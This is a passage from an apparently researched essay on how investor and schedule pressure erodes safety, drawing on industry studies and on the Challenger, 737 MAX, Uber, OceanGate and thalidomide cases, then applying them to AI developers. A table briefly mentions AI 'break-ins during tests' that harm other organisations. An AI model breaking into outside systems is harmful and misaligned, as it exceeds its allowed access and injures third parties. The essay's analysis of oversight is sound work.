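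| Case | Can outsiders see the harm? | Who bears it? | When does the owner pay? | Safety or quality under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | No | People who breathe the air | Rarely | Worse |
| Credit ratings | After a default | Investors | Years later, if ever | Worse, but disputed |
| Nursing homes | Seldom, since many patients are already frail | Patients | Rarely | Worse |
| Protein structures | Specialists can | Later researchers | Rarely | Worse |
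| Workplace injuries | Partly | Workers, and employers in part | Months or years later | Worse under forecasts and debt, better after some buyouts |
| Airline accidents | Yes | Passengers and the airline | At once | Worse at small airlines, no clear effect at large ones |
| Nuclear shutdowns | Yes | Mostly the owner | At once | No worse |

The table fits the idea fairly well, but this is weak support because the idea came from the same results. The industries also differ in many other ways. A fairer test would keep the industry and the type of harm the same and change only what the harm costs the owner.

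Caskey and Ozel come close to such a test in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). They found that the link between earnings forecasts and injuries was weaker in states where injuries raise an employer's compensation costs more. It was also weaker in industries with strong unions and at firms with many government contracts, since governments often refuse bids from companies with poor safety records. Managers under the same kind of pressure therefore seem to take more care when injuries will cost them more.

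Being able to detect poor work does not seem to be enough to prevent it. Specialists can check the quality of a protein structure, yet labs still rushed because the scientific community rewards whoever publishes first. A financial loss to the owner may not prevent harm either if it comes late. Injuries reduce a company's value, but companies short of cash still let injuries increase.

Private equity ownership was associated with worse safety for nursing home patients but better safety for workers in other companies. One possible reason is that injured workers cost an employer money, while a patient's death may cost a nursing home little. Relief from stock market pressure could also explain the difference, since the workers' companies had been publicly traded before and many of the nursing homes probably had not. The available studies cannot separate these explanations.

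### Where AI development fits

Different AI harms fit different parts of this pattern. The placements below are judgements, because nobody has measured how financial pressure affects each kind of harm at AI developers.

| Harm from AI | Can outsiders see it? | Who bears it? | When does the developer pay? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday errors | Yes | Mostly customers | Within weeks, in lost sales | Nuclear shutdowns |
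| Break-ins during tests | Sometimes | Other organisations | Within weeks, if they become public | Airline accidents |
| Gradual harm to users, such as lost skills | Hardly | Users | Years later, if ever | Nursing homes |
| Catastrophe | Not until it happens | Mostly outsiders | Once, up to the value of the company | None |

On this view, pressure from investors and rivals does little harm to the tests that keep a chatbot accurate, and may even improve them. OpenAI's pause after the break-in at Hugging Face is also consistent with it, because although the victim was an outsider, OpenAI faced prompt consequences from its own staff and possibly from the government. Pressure would probably do more damage to precautions against gradual harm and catastrophe.

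The measured effects are much smaller than the one in the worked example about investors, where an early release doubled the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 4%. If pressure raised the 2% risk by 12%, as it did for workplace injuries, the risk would be 2.24%. If a catastrophe would do $10,000 billion of damage to outsiders, that increase would still add $24 billion to their expected loss.

The effect may be larger in AI. Airlines, factories and nuclear plants operate under detailed safety rules, and inspectors can punish owners who cut too much, so the studies measure only the damage that regulation didn't prevent. AI developers have far fewer binding rules and can cut safety work more. OpenAI's cut in testing time for o3 was much larger than any cut the scientists in Hill and Stein's survey said they would make, even if automation explains part of it.

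## Accidents in which schedule or money overrode objectors

After a disaster, investigators can question witnesses and read internal messages to learn what happened inside an organisation when someone objected, which accident statistics cannot show. In four well-known accidents, they found who gave a warning, who could have acted on it, and what happened to the person who spoke up. Only in one of the four, the loss of OceanGate's submersible, did the company clearly get rid of an objector and carry on with more willing people.

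### The Challenger launch

NASA had promised that the space shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap. Its nine flights in 1985 strained its staff and equipment, yet that year it projected 24 flights a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the schedule pressure to this target and to NASA's commitments to its customers. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) acknowledged that Congress, which funds NASA, had added to the pressure.

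The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* reports that Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had an $800 million NASA contract up for renewal in 1986 and faced a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch. If the next contract was worth the same, a delay that raised the chance of losing it by only 1.25 percentage points would have cost Thiokol another $10 million in expected sales.

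On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, the day before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might be about 26°F (−3°C) at liftoff. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between the booster's segments stiffened in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared this to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), a lot of hot gas had escaped past the first ring. The engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least that warm.

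NASA's booster managers objected to the recommendation on a conference call. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol's executives could have stopped the launch. They left the call for half an hour, and Jerry Mason, the most senior, told Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then joined the other executives in approving the launch.

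Lund later testified that NASA normally made Thiokol prove a rocket was ready, but that night he felt he had to prove it would fail. Nobody could have proved that because, as the physicist and Rogers Commission member Richard Feynman pointed out, five of the seals held. The seal that failed destroyed the shuttle 73 seconds after liftoff and killed its crew of seven. The launch director and three other senior officials told the commission that they had never heard about Thiokol's objections.

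The engineers kept their jobs that night. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, forcing another executive, Joe Kilminster, to sign it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Demotes Some Who Approved Shuttle Launch*. A NASA manager testified that Kilminster signed all such documents anyway, so he may not have been replacing McDonald.

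McDonald and Boisjoly suffered more for telling the commission what had happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs* reported that Thiokol moved both to jobs with no direct contact with NASA but denied demoting anyone. A congressman then introduced a resolution that threatened to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts. According to KPBS (2021), the company made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints, and he stayed until 2001. In *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly described isolation and a hostile workplace during the redesign.

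The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". It also blamed poor communication within NASA. The House committee thought the deeper problem was years of bad technical decisions, because every level of shuttle management had received information about the faulty joints and nobody had suggested grounding the fleet.

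### Boeing's 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, which burned less fuel than Boeing's 737. American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Under this pressure, Boeing decided in 2011 to fit new engines to the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It told airlines that their 737 pilots would not need expensive simulator training for the new model, and promised Southwest $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did.

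The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the aircraft was vulnerable if that sensor failed, but Boeing kept the design. Separately, in 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged his superiors to stop production because tired staff were making mistakes. He told Congress about the factory's "alarming state" in 2018 in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (Pierson, 2019).

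Boeing's managers controlled the design and the pace of production. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Boeing did not stop the production line. Pierson retired early in August 2018, and nothing suggests that Boeing forced him out or punished the engineer who had asked about the sensor.

Two months later a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures first among the five main factors congressional investigators identified. Another was "conflicted representation", meaning that the Boeing employees who checked the aircraft for the FAA also answered to Boeing.

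The investigators, Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, mainly blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and weak oversight by the FAA, Business Jet Traveler reports. Pierson's law firm, Constantine Cannon, says the committee also confirmed his concerns about production quality. But faulty assembly is a different problem from the design of MCAS, so the crashes do not show that acting on his warning would have prevented them.

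### Uber's self-driving car

At Uber, the known pressure came from managers. The New York Times reported that the self-driving division aimed to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018. It also reported that the division's leaders in Arizona wanted to give Uber's new chief executive a smooth ride when he visited in April of that year.

Five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The change let it test more cars, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other.

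*Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) describes an email that Robbie Miller, an operations manager, sent days before the crash. Miller warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents" and asked for a culture "rooted in safety". He sent it to the head of the division, other executives and lawyers, who had the authority to take the cars off the road. Arizona's government provided little oversight.

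On March 18, 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. Miller had left Uber by December, when his email became public. The crash came so soon after the email that nobody can tell whether Uber would have acted on it.

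The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a reason for the failures behind it. Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety. The NTSB's chair said Uber "unfortunately did not make safety the top priority", according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). The NTSB's statement of probable cause mentions neither a deadline nor investors, so this case is weaker evidence about pressure than the other three. Uber later put a second person back in each car and created an independent safety department.

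### OceanGate's submersible

The pressure at OceanGate came mostly from its founder and chief executive, Stockton Rush. He wanted to take paying passengers, eventually at $250,000 a seat, to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down, in the Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. Most deep-diving craft have metal hulls and an independent agency's approval, but the Titan had neither. Rush once told an interviewer that "at some point, safety just is pure waste".

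David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the Titan submersible in January 2018. He reported that nobody had scanned the hull properly for hidden flaws, and that the manufacturer had rated the viewport for only 1,300 metres. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, had the final say, and OceanGate fired Lochridge within days. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA. OceanGate then sued him for revealing confidential information, and he dropped the complaint when they settled.

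Rush asked the finance director to take over as chief pilot. She later said this alarmed her because her background was in accounting, and she soon left too. In 2019 the engineering director, Tony Nissen, refused to let the Titan go to the Titanic, and he also lost his job. That year OceanGate found a crack in the hull. The company built another, again from carbon fibre, and began taking passengers to the wreck in 2021. The second hull imploded in June 2023, killing Rush and four others.

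In 2025 the US Coast Guard concluded that the deaths had been preventable. Its investigators criticised the Titan's design, testing and maintenance, and found that OceanGate had used firings and the threat of firing to discourage people from raising safety concerns. They also found that the company had left the Titan outdoors through a Canadian winter because it was short of money, and that this had weakened the hull. They said OSHA had missed a chance to intervene because it was slow to investigate Lochridge's complaint.

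### Overruled, replaced or never heard

| Case | Who created the pressure | What happened to the warning | Did someone more willing replace the objector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | NASA as a customer, and the government that funded it | Thiokol's executives overruled it, and NASA's top officials never heard it | No |
| 737 MAX | A rival, airlines and managers | Managers kept the design and the pace of production | Not as far as anyone knows |
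| Uber | Managers | Executives received it but had not acted by the time of the crash | No |
| OceanGate | The founder, and later a shortage of money | The founder rejected it | Yes, or at least he tried |

None of these inquiries found that private investors had demanded the fatal decision. Congress came closest to the role of an investor, since it funded NASA and wanted frequent flights. Shareholders may have influenced Boeing's priorities, because the company spent more than $40 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and early 2019. The buybacks show that Boeing could have afforded a safer design, but not that any investor opposed one.

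Thiokol needed only Lund's agreement, and he changed his mind, so it had no need to replace the engineers who objected. Whether an objector can be replaced matters only when the project can't go ahead without their cooperation. An AI researcher who argues against releasing a finished model is in Boisjoly's position, while one who refuses to build the model is closer to Lochridge's.

OceanGate's staff became less cautious as a group partly because people who objected left. The Coast Guard's findings suggest that dismissals also frightened those who stayed. The company was small, so each departure mattered more than it would at an AI developer with thousands of employees.

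Protecting Lochridge's job would not by itself have given him the power to stop a dive. At NASA, a rule that sent contractors' objections to the launch director might have been enough to stop the launch, because the director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about them. NASA introduced such a change after the accident.

### Vaughan's account of Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger accident does not depend on any single act of pressure. She told Times Higher Education that, after studying thousands of pages of testimony, she found that managers had followed NASA's rules. She had first believed that they knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule.

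In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan called the process the *normalization of deviance*. Engineers find a fault that the design did not allow for. They study it, conclude that the margin of safety is still large enough, and fly again. When the shuttle returns safely, they treat that amount of damage as normal, so slightly worse damage looks acceptable the next time. In this account, schedule pressure is part of the background, but nobody has to choose the schedule over safety.

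The O-rings fit this pattern well. In July 1985 NASA made the problem a formal reason not to launch, then waived that restriction for six flights in a row. The night before the accident, Thiokol's executives reasoned that a seal could survive three times the worst erosion they had seen. The objectors had also accepted some of the risk. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable continuing to fly in normal temperatures, and in December 1985 McDonald suggested taking an O-ring problem off the list of open issues. McDonald said this was to reduce paperwork, because a full-time team was already working on the problem.

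NASA's clean record was weak evidence of safety. At a 4% risk of disaster per flight, it would have had a 38% chance of completing its first 24 flights without one. An AI developer that shortens its tests and sees no harm after several releases could also overestimate its safety, even if no cautious researcher has left.

The inquiry into the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia applied Vaughan's idea to the foam that had repeatedly struck the spacecraft. This is not independent support, because Vaughan wrote most of the relevant chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The Rogers Commission had described a similar drift, in which NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

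Vaughan's account explains why the shuttle was still flying with a bad joint in January 1986, but it explains less well why Thiokol reversed its advice in half an hour. The engineers had not come to see launching in such cold as normal, and nobody ran a new test during the break. Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, but Lund said they had made him wonder what he had missed. Pressure from NASA, the customer, seems to explain the reversal better.

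### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, had just joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when the drug company Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, Merrell could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and declared the application incomplete, so the 60 days started again each time Merrell resubmitted it.

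Merrell contacted the FDA about fifty times and complained to Kelsey's superiors, who supported her. Early in 1961 she read a report in a British medical journal that linked thalidomide to nerve damage. She then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which Merrell did not have. That November a German doctor connected the drug with severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. It harmed far fewer in the United States, though some women there received it because Merrell had given doctors more than two million tablets for trials.

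Kelsey's decision held mainly because Merrell could not replace her. If each reviewer had a 50% chance of approving the drug, a company that could try five reviewers in turn and needed only one approval would succeed 97% of the time. Her superiors could have reassigned the file, so their support also mattered.

Thiokol's executives could also block a launch, but they depended on NASA for a large contract, whereas Kelsey's salary did not depend on Merrell. The burden of proof also differed, since Merrell had to show that its drug was safe, while Thiokol's engineers had to show that their rocket would fail. The auditors AI developers hire under the White House Accord have much less protection than Kelsey had.

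### The problem of choosing disasters

These four cases are famous because they ended badly, so they can't show how often pressure overrides an objector or how often that leads to harm. Suppose managers overrule 1,000 warnings and ten of those projects end in disaster. An investigator who starts with the ten disasters will find an overruled warning every time but won't hear about the other 990 projects. The investigator also can't tell from the ten disasters whether managers overrule most warnings or overruled only these 1,000 out of a million.

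Hindsight adds to the problem, because somebody in a large organisation has usually worried about almost everything, and investigators look for the person who worried about the part that failed. Kelsey's case has the opposite bias. She is famous because the drug she delayed was dangerous, while few people remember a reviewer who delayed a useful one.

The argument on the night before Challenger's launch shows that looking only at failures can mislead. NASA's managers pointed out that O-rings had been damaged on a launch at 75°F (24°C) as well as on the coldest one, so temperature did not seem to matter. The Rogers Commission later plotted the damaged flights alone, then added the undamaged ones. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

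Comparisons of safer and less safe companies, such as studies of airlines and workplaces, avoid part of this problem. To measure how often objectors are right and what happens to them, researchers would also need records of warnings from projects that went well. AI developers could record every formal safety objection, who decided on it, and whether the objector was still in the same job a year later.
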